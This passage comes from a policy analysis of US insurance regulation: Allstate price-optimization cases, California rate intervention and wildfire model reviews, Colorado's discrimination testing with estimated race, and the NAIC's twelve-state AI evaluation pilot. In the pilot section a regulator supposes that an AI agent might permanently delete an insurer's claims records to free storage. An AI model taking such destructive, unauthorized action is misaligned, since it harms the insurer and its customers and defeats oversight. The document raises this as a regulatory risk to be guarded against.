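Customers had less success than regulators. In a class action filed in 2015, California policyholders accused Allstate of a different form of price optimization. The court sent the question to the state insurance commissioner. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) describes expert evidence from that proceeding. An actuary for the state said that Allstate had given unduly small discounts to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, who were unlikely to shop around. A consultant for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog put the total overcharge at about $1 billion. Allstate denied using price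 optimization in California and pointed out that the state had approved the plan in 2011.

The parties settled for $25 million, about $21 for each of the 1.2 million policyholders before legal fees. Allstate also agreed to file a new plan without price optimization, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tycko & Zavareei (*$25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance Pricing*).

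In Texas, customers sued after The Markup's investigation and lost. On March 10, 2026, a federal appeals court held that the filed-rate doctrine barred their case (Mealey's, *Filed-Rate Doctrine Bars Class Action Against Allstate, 5th Circuit Affirms*, 2026). Under this doctrine, customers generally cannot ask a court to second-guess rates an insurer has filed with its regulator. A weak review can therefore leave customers worse off than no review, because the filing may protect the insurer from a lawsuit even if the regulator missed a problem with the rates.

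Dailey (2026) reports in *Moss introduces bill to ban ‘predatory’ price optimization by insurance companies* that a Michigan state senator introduced a bill in June 2026 to ban price optimization in car and home insurance, almost twelve years after Michigan's regulator asked Allstate about the practice.

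## Wildfire models and public challenge in California

Californians, unlike the Texas customers who sued Allstate, can object to a rate before the regulator approves it, and objectors who contribute to the decision can recover their costs. Voters created this system by passing Proposition 103 in November 1988. Harvey Rosenfield wrote the measure and founded Consumer Watchdog, which still uses it to challenge insurers.

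### How an outsider gets into a rate case

Under Proposition 103's prior approval rule, an insurer has to prove to the insurance commissioner that a new rate is justified. The department announces each application, and anyone can inspect what the insurer submits and petition to intervene. An intervenor becomes a party to the case and can demand documents, question witnesses and present its own experts.

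A consumer has 45 days from the announcement to request a hearing. The commissioner must grant the request if the insurer wants to raise home or car rates by more than 7%. For a smaller increase, the commissioner can refuse but must give written reasons. If nobody requests a hearing and the commissioner doesn't order one, the rate counts as approved after 60 days. Most other applications have a limit of 180 days.

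To recover its fees, an intervenor must have made a "substantial contribution" to the commissioner's decision, but it can qualify even if the commissioner refused the hearing it asked for. The award must match the market rate for reasonable work, according to *The California Department of Insurance Submits Its Final Proposal* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. The insurer's customers may end up paying the cost.

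### State Farm General's emergency request

State Farm General, State Farm's California home insurer, covers about one in five of the state's homeowners. In June and July 2024 it filed three applications for large rate increases. It also asked the California Department of Insurance to raise the usual ceiling on its premiums, under an exception for insurers whose solvency is in danger. Consumer Watchdog petitioned to intervene and requested a hearing on all three applications. On the sixtieth day after the announcement of each application, State Farm waived its right to automatic approval, which allowed the review to continue. These dates come from the department's *Stipulation and Request for Proposed Decision and Order re Rate Application* (2026), the settlement the parties signed.

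The Palisades and Eaton fires broke out in Los Angeles on January 7, 2025. Four weeks later, State Farm asked for an immediate rate increase and offered to refund the money with interest if the commissioner later found the rates excessive. Department staff agreed to an interim rate within four days. Commissioner Ricardo Lara sent State Farm questions, met the parties twice, published the transcripts, and ordered a hearing before an administrative law judge.

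Consumer Watchdog argued in *Commissioner Lara Approves Unjustified $749 Million State Farm Home Insurance Rate Hike* that State Farm should justify its rates before customers paid them. It complained that customers had to pay at once while the company could wait months "before having to show its math". According to the legal blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, the group also raised concerns about State Farm General's transfer of nearly $1 billion in subrogation recoveries, money that insurers get back from whoever caused a loss.

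The judge, Karl-Fredric Seligman, heard evidence for three days in April. He found that State Farm had made a prima facie case of "extraordinary financial distress", meaning one that succeeds unless rebutted. Lara adopted his decision on May 13 (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner Lara adopts judge's ruling on State Farm emergency rates*, 2025). Homeowners' rates rose by 17% instead of the requested 22%. State Farm also had to obtain $400 million from its parent company through a surplus note, a loan that regulators count as capital, and could not start dropping new blocks of policies that year.

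State Farm was the first insurer to win interim relief in a prior approval case under Proposition 103, according to *California's Approval of Interim Rate Relief for State Farm* (Baysinger, Duchene and colleagues, 2025). In this legal blog post, they objected that the decision relied mainly on unaudited internal documents and financial forecasts, without a full actuarial review. The promise of refunds partly answers this objection, but customers get a refund only if somebody later shows that they overpaid.

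### A settlement instead of a hearing

Insurance Journal reported that a week after winning the interim increase, State Farm again requested the full amount it had originally sought. The parties began preparing for a hearing that Seligman expected to last up to four weeks. According to his account in the California Department of Insurance's *Order Adopting Proposed Decision Approving Stipulation, Additional Agreement and Order* (2026), much of the slowest work concerned secrecy. The parties disagreed over whether some of State Farm's material would become public later or stay secret permanently, and whether a party to the case could be denied access to it. State Farm said it would appeal before the hearing if necessary to protect the material.

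In December 2025 the parties asked Seligman to pause the case so they could negotiate. They signed a settlement on March 6, 2026, and Lara approved it on July 23.

| Policy type | First request, 2024 | Emergency request, Feb. 2025 | Interim increase, May 2025 | Final increase, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 30% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Renters | 52% | 15% | 15% | 15.65% |
| Condo owners | 36% | 15% | 15% | 5.8% |
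| Rental dwellings | 38% | 38% | 38% | 32.8% |

Condo owners and landlords get refunds. A condo owner who paid $1,000 a year before the increases paid $1,150 under the interim rate but should have paid $1,058, so the refund for a full year is $92 plus 10% interest. State Farm also agreed not to start any new block non-renewals of homeowners' policies in 2026, to file new rates by June 2027, and to give a one-time 2.5% discount once its finances improve enough.

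It also promised to keep insuring, through 2026, some customers it had planned to drop who had filed claims after the Los Angeles fires. The parties agreed that this promise would be void unless the final order included a finding that it was not unfair discrimination. Lara expressly made no finding on the issue, so the promise appears to have lapsed.

The settlement ended the secrecy dispute without a ruling and also ended the review of State Farm's methods. The department and Consumer Watchdog agreed to the final percentages but declined to endorse the company's models or individual factors. If State Farm uses the same models in its next filing, reviewers will have no decision from this case on whether they are sound.

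Most of the $530 million in Consumer Watchdog's *State Farm Settlement Saving California Consumers Approximately $530 Million Receives Final Approval* is the gap between the rates State Farm originally filed and the final ones, which is a generous measure of an intervenor's effect. The 17% increase for homeowners first appeared in a deal between State Farm and the department that Consumer Watchdog opposed, and the settlement lowered rates from their interim level only for condo owners and landlords. But State Farm was again seeking a 30% increase for homeowners and dropped that request while facing a well-prepared opponent. Nobody can know how much the department would have allowed if it had reviewed the case alone.

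### The dispute over delay and cost

State Farm's first application took almost 25 months. Insurers say California's process makes it hard to charge prices that reflect climate risk and rebuilding costs, and many have stopped selling new policies. Groups representing homeowners, farmers, builders and small businesses backed tighter rules for intervenors as a way of "reducing unjustified delays", according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara advances first overhaul of intervenor process in 35 years* (2026).

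Lara's complaint was mostly about money. Intervenors received more than $14.4 million between 2013 and 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara's landmark transparency and accountability reforms now in effect* (2026). The department credits its own staff with saving customers $6.6 billion in premiums from 2019 through 2025, and says they cut a Farmers request from 6.9% to about 1.5% without any award to an intervenor. In *Letter to groups opposing accountability and transparency reforms* (2026), Lara wrote that the savings came through expert review, "not through duplicative filings or fee-driven participation".

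Rosenfield replied that Proposition 103 exists to stop insurers from imposing large increases without independent scrutiny. Consumer Watchdog (2026) said in written comments that the proposed rules would create new barriers to taking part and being paid, in conflict with what voters had approved.

The cost complaint looks weak, since $14.4 million over that period is only about $1 million a year for the whole state. The delay complaint is more serious, but the State Farm case doesn't support it very well. State Farm gave up the deadlines itself, it was collecting higher rates from June 2025, and many of the slowest disputes were about its own trade secrets.

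Lara withdrew his first proposal in June 2026, after objections from Consumer Watchdog (2026). The state office that reviews regulations approved the new rules on August 11, and they took effect the same day. The California Department of Insurance's *Notice of New Regulation Effective August 11, 2026* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Judges have no authority over a rate application until the commissioner orders a hearing or sends them the case.
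- Judges must publish a status update at least every 30 days.
- Intervenors need a good reason to raise an issue that was not in their petition.
- Nonprofit intervenors that want to be paid must submit their tax returns, disclose conflicts of interest from the past 24 months, and give evidence of how they find out what consumers think.
- The commissioner will cut fees for work that was duplicative, excessive or not reasonably necessary when the intervenor did it.

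The disclosure rules are easy to defend, since insurers already disclose a great deal. The rule on duplication could do more damage, because an independent check consists partly of repeating someone else's calculation, and an intervenor that confirms the department's figure may now have trouble getting paid.

In October Lara added an optional review before insurers file rate applications. According to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026), department reviewers examine a draft and publish their initial range for the rate, the problems they found and the projected savings. If their figure is lower than the insurer's, the insurer can accept it or send more evidence. Intervenors keep their rights once the insurer formally applies. But Balber, writing for Consumer Watchdog, argued in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on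 Rising Insurance Rates* (2026) that such rules would have blocked $2.6 billion of past savings.

Publishing the department's analysis early helps outsiders, but an intervenor would then join a case in which the insurer and the department may have agreed on a rate. The intervenor would find it harder to prove a substantial contribution to a result that both had already announced.

### Why California let in wildfire models

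For decades California was the only state that barred catastrophe models from rate setting. Insurers had to estimate wildfire losses from their own past claims. Like Florida's average of past hurricanes, this method was easy to check but could understate a growing risk. *As insurers leave California, one vows to cover additional risky homes* (Rahim, 2025) quotes Michael Wara, director of Stanford's Climate and Energy Policy Program, as saying that prices were "out of whack with the risk". Since 2022, seven of the state's twelve largest insurers had paused or stopped writing property insurance.

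Regulations that took effect on December 12, 2024 let insurers use wildfire models to project their total losses, but only if they commit to selling more policies in areas where wildfire has made insurance scarce. *The First PRID*, an essay by the fire engineer Wittasek, explains the main standard, which requires an insurer's share of homes in those areas to reach 85% of its share statewide. If an insurer has 10% of the state market and those areas contain a million homes, it must insure 85,000 of them. The alternatives include a standard based on a 5% increase and special terms for small insurers. An insurer that doesn't make reasonable progress must file new rates without a model.

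### Reviewing a model before anyone files a rate

The regulations also created a voluntary procedure for examining a model in advance, the Pre-Application Required Information Determination (PRID). An insurer that skips it can still use the model but has to submit the department's whole wildfire checklist with its rate application.

The process begins when someone, usually the modeller, petitions the Model Advisor, the department official who runs these reviews. The petition names the exact version of the model and gives reasons for a review. The department must post it within three business days. Supporters and critics have three more business days to respond, and the Model Advisor rules within ten.

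Anyone can then ask to take part within five business days of the notice that a review has started, according to the California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025). Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement before the modeller hands over any information. The Model Advisor can hire outside experts and decides what participants may demand from the modeller.

The public can read the California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025), though not the answers to it. Its six groups of guidelines closely follow Florida's six groups of hurricane standards, with wildfire hazard in place of meteorology. A further part covers how each insurer uses the model. The checklist also asks for maps of where the model predicts fires will burn, the sizes of its simulated fires, comparisons with past fires, and projected losses for different kinds of house.

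The department also gives the modeller test cases to run. Suppose the model estimates a house's average annual wildfire loss at $900. The reviewers might ask for a second run in which the only change is that the brush near the walls has been cleared. If the estimated loss rises, the modeller would need to explain why. This kind of test shows whether the model responds sensibly to a change, but not whether the original $900 estimate was right.

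The checklist defines a reference record of California wildfires from 1970 to 2020 for comparisons with real fires. The record excludes the Los Angeles fires of 2025, but modellers may use more recent data of their own.

California's checklist includes expert certification forms like Florida's, but the department waives them in a PRID and requires them only when an insurer files a model that has not been through one. That seems backwards, because a PRID covers every insurer that later uses the model, while a filing covers only one.

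The Model Advisor must close the record within 90 business days of the confidentiality order, unless there is good cause for delay, and issue a determination within 15 business days after that. A public notice follows. The determination lasts four years unless the modeller makes a substantive change to the model.

### Verisk, Karen Clark & Company and the models since

Verisk, a data company that also has an accepted hurricane model in Florida, petitioned on January 2, 2025, the first day the department accepted petitions. Its wildfire model simulates up to 100,000 years of weather and the fires larger than 100 acres that might start in it. It models how each fire spreads based on vegetation, terrain and wind, including spread by embers that start new fires ahead of the front. It then estimates damage to each building from the length of the flames, with six further adjustments for factors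 such as cleared space around a house.

Allstate, Nationwide and USAA supported the review. Consumer Watchdog, the Stanford program and Lloyd Dixon, an economist at the research organization RAND, took part. The Model Advisor, Kara Voss, held 13 meetings with the modeller and the participants. They watched a demonstration and then examined each component of the model. Voss read confidential documents, including input and output logs and the test case results. She issued the determination on July 24, 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025).

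A week later she issued one for Karen Clark & Company's wildfire model. That review took ten meetings, and no member of the public remained at the end. Voss had admitted two organizations, but both withdrew, according to a footnote in the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025). She gave no reason for their withdrawal.

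Uncertainty about payment may have discouraged outside experts from joining the model reviews. When Consumer Watchdog joined the Verisk review, Voss ruled that taking part did not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A participant can request payment only after an insurer has filed a rate application that relies on the model and the commissioner has resolved it. Wittasek imagines a lawyer who puts in $200,000 worth of time and might wait two years for payment or never receive it. Outside experts could do the most good per hour in model reviews, since many insurers may use the same model, but the state is most reluctant to pay for their help there.

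Moody's received the third determination in August 2025. The California Department of Insurance replaced its preliminary test cases with a final set that December, after all three models had completed their reviews. A review of Cotality's wildfire model also began in December, with an insurance firm and a community fire safety group taking part. The department's page on its *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* still listed that review as under way in April 2026.

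### What a determination settles

A determination specifies which information about a model an insurer must include in rate filings that rely on it. It does not approve any rate. The insurer must still prove that its rates are justified, and an intervenor can still argue that the model is wrong or that the insurer misused it. Florida's commission settles more in advance because it votes on the model itself.

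The department's letters make this limit easy to miss. Voss wrote that she had reviewed each model "to ensure it measures up to applicable regulatory standards" and that the required information "establishes the model meets" those standards. Rahim reported in a news article that the department had "approved" the models. A judge in a later rate case might reasonably give some weight to the regulator's view that a model meets the standards, even though the procedure was not a trial and no participant could fully contest the model's merits.

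Confidentiality follows the same two stages. The required information stays confidential until an insurer files a complete application that uses the model, and then it becomes public. A modeller can therefore keep it secret only if no insurer files with the model. California requires more disclosure than Florida, which has no such second stage.

Critics doubt that the second stage reveals enough. Ben Armstrong, Consumer Watchdog's actuary, told Rahim that the public used to be able to follow an insurer's catastrophe calculation step by step. Now, he said, insurers rely on "a black-box catastrophe model" and "we can't check the numbers." He said this in August 2025, just after the first insurer filed with a reviewed model. The required information should have been public by then.

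The department responds that it combines rigorous public review with protection for trade secrets. Both sides may be right. Documents can explain how a model works and how it performed on test cases, but an outsider who wants to reproduce an insurer's projected losses needs to run the model on that insurer's policies. When projections were based on historical claims, an outsider could reproduce them with a spreadsheet.

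### The first filings

Mercury, the state's third-largest home insurer, was the first to use a reviewed model. On August 15, 2025, Mercury Insurance (2025) announced a filing based on Verisk's model and said it would be able to sell more policies in areas of higher wildfire risk. It requested an average increase of 6.9%, just under the 7% hearing threshold. Farmers had also requested 6.9%, so the threshold evidently affects what insurers request. Wittasek had expected the first filing based on a wildfire model to be the real test of the new system, but because Mercury stayed under the threshold, a hearing on the model was not guaranteed.

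The department announced in December 2025 that it had approved Mercury's filing and one from CSAA, the fifth-largest home insurer. Mercury committed to more than 6,000 new policies over two years and more than 38,000 in the long term, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025). The department listed six companies that had promised to grow in the state, including Farmers and USAA.

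Mercury's figures suggest that such a promise can be modest. The company estimated that it had 6.5% of the statewide market but only 2.9% in wildfire-distressed areas, where the 85% standard would require about 5.5%. In its filing, Mercury was "aiming to grow by 15 percent" in those areas, which would bring it to roughly 3.3% if the number of insured homes there stayed the same. Consumer Watchdog said the regulations did not guarantee any expansion. Wara agreed that the language was slippery but said insurers would not have accepted rules without flexibility.

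The next commissioner, Jane Kim, may change much of this. Kim, a consumer advocate, won the November 2026 election to replace Lara and plans to review his changes (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). She has also proposed a mandatory public program to insure existing homes against wildfire, which would need the support of the legislature and the governor. Under that program, private insurers would have much less use for wildfire models in setting home insurance rates. But Kim wants premiums to depend partly on each home's risk, so the state would have to estimate that risk itself.

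## Tests of insurers' AI systems in Colorado and a twelve-state pilot

The reviews so far mostly check whether prices follow expected cost, and even the NAIC's technical reviewers do not look for racial disparities. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, was meant to make insurers check for such disparities themselves.

### Colorado's law and its two sets of rules

The law covers data that insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting, such as credit scores, social media habits, purchases, education, occupation and court records. It also covers algorithms and predictive models that use such data. Insurers may not use any of these in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression.

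Colorado defines unfair discrimination by insurers' data and models more broadly than ordinary rate law does. The data or model must correlate with a protected characteristic, and its use must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for that group that exceeds the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs. Cost is therefore still a limited defense. If an outside score makes one group pay 10% more, the difference would probably stand if that group's expected claims were also 10% higher. If they were only 4% higher, the insurer would have to justify the rest of the difference.

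Colorado's Division of Insurance writes the detailed rules for one line of insurance at a time. Its governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect for life insurers in November 2023. An insurer must have written principles, board oversight, an inventory of its outside data and models, a process for choosing vendors, and documentation of how it tests for unfair discrimination. It remains responsible for models it buys from vendors and must report regularly to the division. In 2025 the division extended the rule to private car insurance and health benefit plans.

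The testing rule has moved more slowly. The division published a draft in September 2023 that covers only life insurance underwriting. An early 2024 JD Supra article predicted that Colorado would adopt testing requirements, but the division had not done so by the time it extended the governance rule. At the start of 2026, Colorado therefore had governance requirements for life, car and health insurers but not for home insurers, and its detailed test was still a draft that applied only to life insurers.

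### Estimating race from a name and an address

Colorado's law does not require insurers to collect their customers' race, and most don't have it. Under the draft testing rule, life insurers would estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of common surnames and of small geographic areas, and the method combines the two. Leaving out the first name, the formula for a Black applicant is:

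P(Black | surname, area) = (s × a) ÷ (the sum of s × a over all racial groups)

Here s is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and a is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in that area.

Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 4 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 73%. If the area's two figures were reversed, the probability would be about 14%.

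The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. A first name adds another factor to each product. The method is less reliable for people in mixed neighborhoods whose surnames are common in several groups, and it can give misleading results when people change their names at marriage.

### A test of outcomes between two groups

Suppose a life insurer uses a credit-based score to decide on applications. It adds up the race probabilities for its 10,000 applicants and gets totals of 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants.

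| Credit score | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 6,000 | 5,700 (95%) | 900 | 855 (95%) |
| Weaker | 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | 1,100 | 825 (75%) |
| All | 8,000 | 7,200 (90%) | 2,000 | 1,680 (84%) |

The gap in approvals is 6 percentage points. Under Colorado's draft, a gap needs further study if it is statistically significant and at least 5 points. If the insurer treats the estimated races as known, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer would then test each variable in its outside data to find which ones contributed.

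An insurer with the same practices but only 500 applicants would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Its 6-point gap would not be statistically significant, so the insurer would pass. Any test that depends on statistical significance has this weakness, which regulators could reduce by combining several years of a small insurer's applications.

Insurers can object that errors in the race estimates distort the result, and the size of the distortion can be surprising. Suppose names and addresses divide a different insurer's applicants into two equal groups. Everyone in the first group has an 80% probability of being Black, everyone in the second has a 10% probability, and the insurer approves 82% of the first group and 89% of the second. There are two common ways to estimate the racial gap:

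- **Weighting.** The insurer counts each applicant as partly Black and partly white, according to the probabilities. Approval rates come out at about 82.8% and 87.7%, a gap of 4.9 points.
- **Regression.** The insurer measures how approval changes with the probability. Approval falls by 7 points as the probability rises by 70 points, which implies a gap of 10 points between people who are certainly Black and people who are certainly white.

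The weighted figure is right if the insurer's decisions depend on something that affects everyone in a neighborhood alike, while the regression figure is right if approvals differ by race in the same way wherever people live. We cannot tell from the estimates alone which condition holds, and with a 5-point threshold, whether the insurer passes could depend on which formula is used.

Because the method only has to work for groups, it can tolerate many individual errors, provided they are unrelated to the insurer's decisions, which the example puts in doubt. A stronger defense of the method is that regulators can measure its error. Mortgage lenders generally have to ask applicants about race, so researchers can compare estimates with the recorded answers. An insurer could also ask a sample of its customers to state their race voluntarily, and keep the answers from the staff who set prices.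 That seems worth the trouble whenever a result is close to the threshold.

The other dispute is about controls. In the table above, Black and white applicants with similar credit scores have identical approval rates. Controlling for credit score therefore removes the gap, and the insurer can report that it treats similar people alike. But credit score is the outside data that the law covers, so controlling for it hides the effect the test is meant to detect.

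Insurers have a fair point that a comparison without controls would blame them for real differences in risk, for example if one group of applicants is older or smokes more. Colorado's draft allows controls only for policy type, coverage amount, age, gender and tobacco use, which is a reasonable first step because none of the five is outside data. But the list omits medical history, a common reason for declining applicants, so a gap between groups should prompt an inquiry but cannot prove discrimination. The cost defense also takes a long time to check in life insurance, since most customers live for decades after they buy a policy.

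New York has taken a similar approach. A commentator quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* said the state's proposed guidance included "detailed quantitative testing obligations" that extended to vendors' tools. New York issued the final version in July 2024.

### The model bulletin of 2023

Most other states that have acted on insurers' AI have asked insurers to govern it but have not prescribed a test. On December 4, 2023, the NAIC's members voted unanimously for a model bulletin, a notice that each state's regulator can adopt and send to insurers, according to JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area*. The bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions they make with AI, and describes the written program regulators expect, including risk management, vendor oversight, and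 validation and retesting of AI systems. In December 2025, Hawaii became the 25th state to adopt it, according to InsureReinsure.

Connecticut adopted its own version of the NAIC model AI bulletin in February 2024 and added an annual certification. According to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024), this replaced an earlier notice and certification about insurers' use of big data, and the firm wondered whether the state was taking a softer position on data. On the Connecticut Insurance Department's current form, an officer affirms that the statements are true "to the best of my knowledge and belief". An insurer can instead attach an explanation of how it complies by other means. The form also commits the insurer to hand over documents on request, which is probably more useful to an examiner than the signature.

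### Four exhibits

The bulletin gave examiners no common set of questions, so an NAIC working group wrote one, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), the group changed the name to reduce confusion about the document's purpose, since it is not a certification, a rating or a new law. Regulators can use it during regular examinations of insurers' finances or treatment of customers, or send it separately as a questionnaire.

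Version 5.0 appears in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models it uses in each area of business, such as underwriting and claims, and an inventory of models with a risk level for each |
| B | Its governance program, as a narrative or a checklist, including who is responsible, how it tests systems and how it oversees vendors |
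| C | Fifteen items on each high-risk model, including its version, purpose, limitations, last test date and any action by regulators |
| D | The data its models use, from a list of 24 types such as aerial imagery, income, job history and voice analysis, and the source of each |

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only where the risk is low. They can also drop questions that do not fit the examination.

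Exhibit C and the NAIC's definitions would have helped the states that reviewed Allstate's pricing plan. Exhibit C covers any regulatory action over a model, such as Maryland's disapproval, and even informal agreements, as far as the law lets the insurer disclose them. The definitions list "retention modeling" as an example of underwriting and "price optimization" as an example of ratemaking, so an insurer would find it harder to leave such models out of its inventory. The definitions do not mention that many states ban price optimization.

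Insurers set their own criteria for high-risk models, so they largely decide which models appear in Exhibit C. The NAIC partly corrects for this by having insurers rate inherent risk, the risk before any controls, so an insurer cannot rate a claims model as low-risk just because an employee reviews its decisions. Regulators can also compare the high-risk list with the full inventory and ask about a model the insurer left off.

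The NAIC counts an AI decision as an "adverse consumer outcome" only if it harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. An insurer that considers its pricing legal could therefore conclude that its pricing model carries no risk of such outcomes, though an examiner would want to check whether the pricing is legal.

The public has no part in this process. States keep the answers confidential as far as their laws allow, and unlike in a California rate case, no intervenor can question them.

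### What happened in the pilot

Twelve states began testing the exhibits in March 2026, in a pilot due to run through September: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The NAIC had planned for the states to meet monthly, but they met almost every week. Some used the exhibits in examinations they had already scheduled, and others sent them as a questionnaire.

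Insurers' trade groups heavily criticized the project before it began, Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. One association, commenting on version 2.0, asked the NAIC to remove Exhibit D. It called the exhibit an "overly burdensome manual process", found some of the data types unclear, and suggested that the NAIC's privacy group handle the subject instead. Companies also commented on who should receive the questions and what the terms meant.

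Regulators kept Exhibit D but shortened it. An insurer now lists the models that rely on the listed data only once, instead of repeating the answer for every type of data. Regulators can also adapt the list of data types to the line of insurance. The NAIC made this change partly because one row covers ethnicity and race.

The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes shows that much of the trouble in the pilot was about definitions. Earlier drafts had not clearly separated an AI system from an AI model. An insurer whose claims system contains one model that reads photographs and another that estimates repair costs needs to know whether to count one or two. Version 5.0 defines both terms and specifies which to count in each column. Regulators also found that earlier drafts had only implied some requests, including the one for a model inventory, so they wrote these out. Insurers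 now give a document name and page number for each checklist answer, which lets an examiner check it.

Materiality, the size at which something matters enough to report, caused a different problem. The NAIC borrowed its definition from financial examinations, where it means a dollar amount large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. If a faulty model overcharges 300 customers by $500 each, the $150,000 total would not be material at a large insurer. Version 5.0 has separate columns for models that directly affect consumers, but the form also has a materiality threshold, which regulators may let the company choose. Examiners concerned about consumers should probably set their own threshold.

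The working group also had to decide how to treat GLMs, which states already review in rate filings, and it heard from actuarial organizations in July. Version 5.0 classes GLMs as machine learning but counts them separately, so a regulator can ask fewer questions of an insurer that uses nothing newer. Keeping GLMs in scope makes sense, since the NAIC's practice filing, which included a factor for guitar purchases, used one. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the pilot's scope as expanding.

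The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment in fall 2026 and a vote on version 7.0 at its November meeting. It is unclear whether the vote took place. Adoption would have limited legal effect because the exhibits are optional and each state relies on its own examination powers. Some pilot states have continued on their own. In mid-November, California was asking insurers about their use of AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

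### Generative AI and vendors' models

In Exhibit A, insurers count generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, together with agentic AI, which takes a series of steps toward a goal without a person's input at each one. The NAIC classifies large language models as neural networks. In Exhibit B, insurers explain how they assess a system's autonomy and whether its actions are reversible. They also describe how they find and fix errors, and say whether a person is involved and whether they reduced staff when they introduced the system.

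These questions suit a system that has no table of factors to examine. But most of Exhibit C was easier to answer for older models. An insurer can report a fraud model's accuracy as a percentage, but for a chatbot that answers coverage questions, it first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer and which of the many possible questions to test.

An insurer that uses a vendor's model names the vendor and states whether the vendor built the model specifically for it and whether it can modify the model. It must also describe how it tests and monitors vendors' systems. The insurer answers on the vendor's behalf, so it can report only what it knows about the model, which may be little. In a rate filing, regulators can at least try to question the vendor directly.

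At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, argued that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. He recommended contracts that give insurers testing rights and notice of important updates, but said such terms can be hard to get. Many insurers may also depend on the same vendor, and each sees only its own dependence. A regulator who collects the exhibits from many companies could count how often the same vendor appears.

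At the same meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance department said that an employee can correct false information a chatbot gives a customer, but an insurer might never recover if an AI agent permanently deletes its claims records to free up storage space. Imsirovic said most of the agentic systems he sees are still early pilots, usually in low-stakes roles.

### Examining the company or examining the model

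An insurer can pass an examination of its governance and fail an examination of its model. Suppose the model marks 1,000 of 20,000 claims a year for a fraud investigation. A governance examiner finds the model listed in the inventory, with a risk rating, a board-approved policy, and a validation report from March. A model examiner reviews the 1,000 claims and finds that only 60 were fraudulent, or that customers in some ZIP codes are twice as likely to be investigated over similar claims.

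Governance review can cover hundreds of models in one examination, which helps departments that have no actuary. It still works when a vendor refuses to reveal its model, and it addresses what happens after an examiner leaves. Colorado's governance rule applied to three lines of insurance before the state had a final testing rule for any of them, probably because insurers accept a duty to keep documents more readily than a numerical threshold.

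Its main weakness is that insurers can have good documents and bad models. Imsirovic told the regulators that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. Insurers most consistently tell him that a human is in the loop, but they mostly say this in conversation, and he sees little documentation of it. He suggested asking for specific cases instead. An insurer should be able to show one in which an employee overruled the system, or in which monitoring found a problem and the company limited the model's use. He said a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence.

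Model review is stronger on the facts but can go out of date quickly. Florida's hurricane commission handles this by accepting one exact version and suspending it if its results change. This would not be enough for an AI agent, whose behavior also depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and computing budget. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attempted simulated cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved performance by 59% without retraining, so a regulator who had approved the model by version number would have seen no change.

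The two kinds of examination work best in sequence. Regulators can use the inventory to choose a few models with large effects on customers, then test those models on real cases. The NAIC's instructions allow for this, since examiners are supposed to take the answers into account when deciding what to do next. But the exhibits include no test, and an insurer's statement that it checked for unfair discrimination is reliable only if the check was sound. Colorado's draft provides a test for one decision in one line of insurance.

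Connecticut may be the first pilot state to add more testing. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the state proposed requiring insurers to test these AI systems continually and have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. Repeated tests could catch a vendor's update or a gradual decline that an annual certificate would miss. How much they catch will depend on whether insurers must compare outcomes between groups, as in Colorado's draft, or may choose their own measures. The halting requirement is easier to verify, since an examiner can ask the insurer to stop a running system and time how long it takes.

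## State approval of county property values in Ohio

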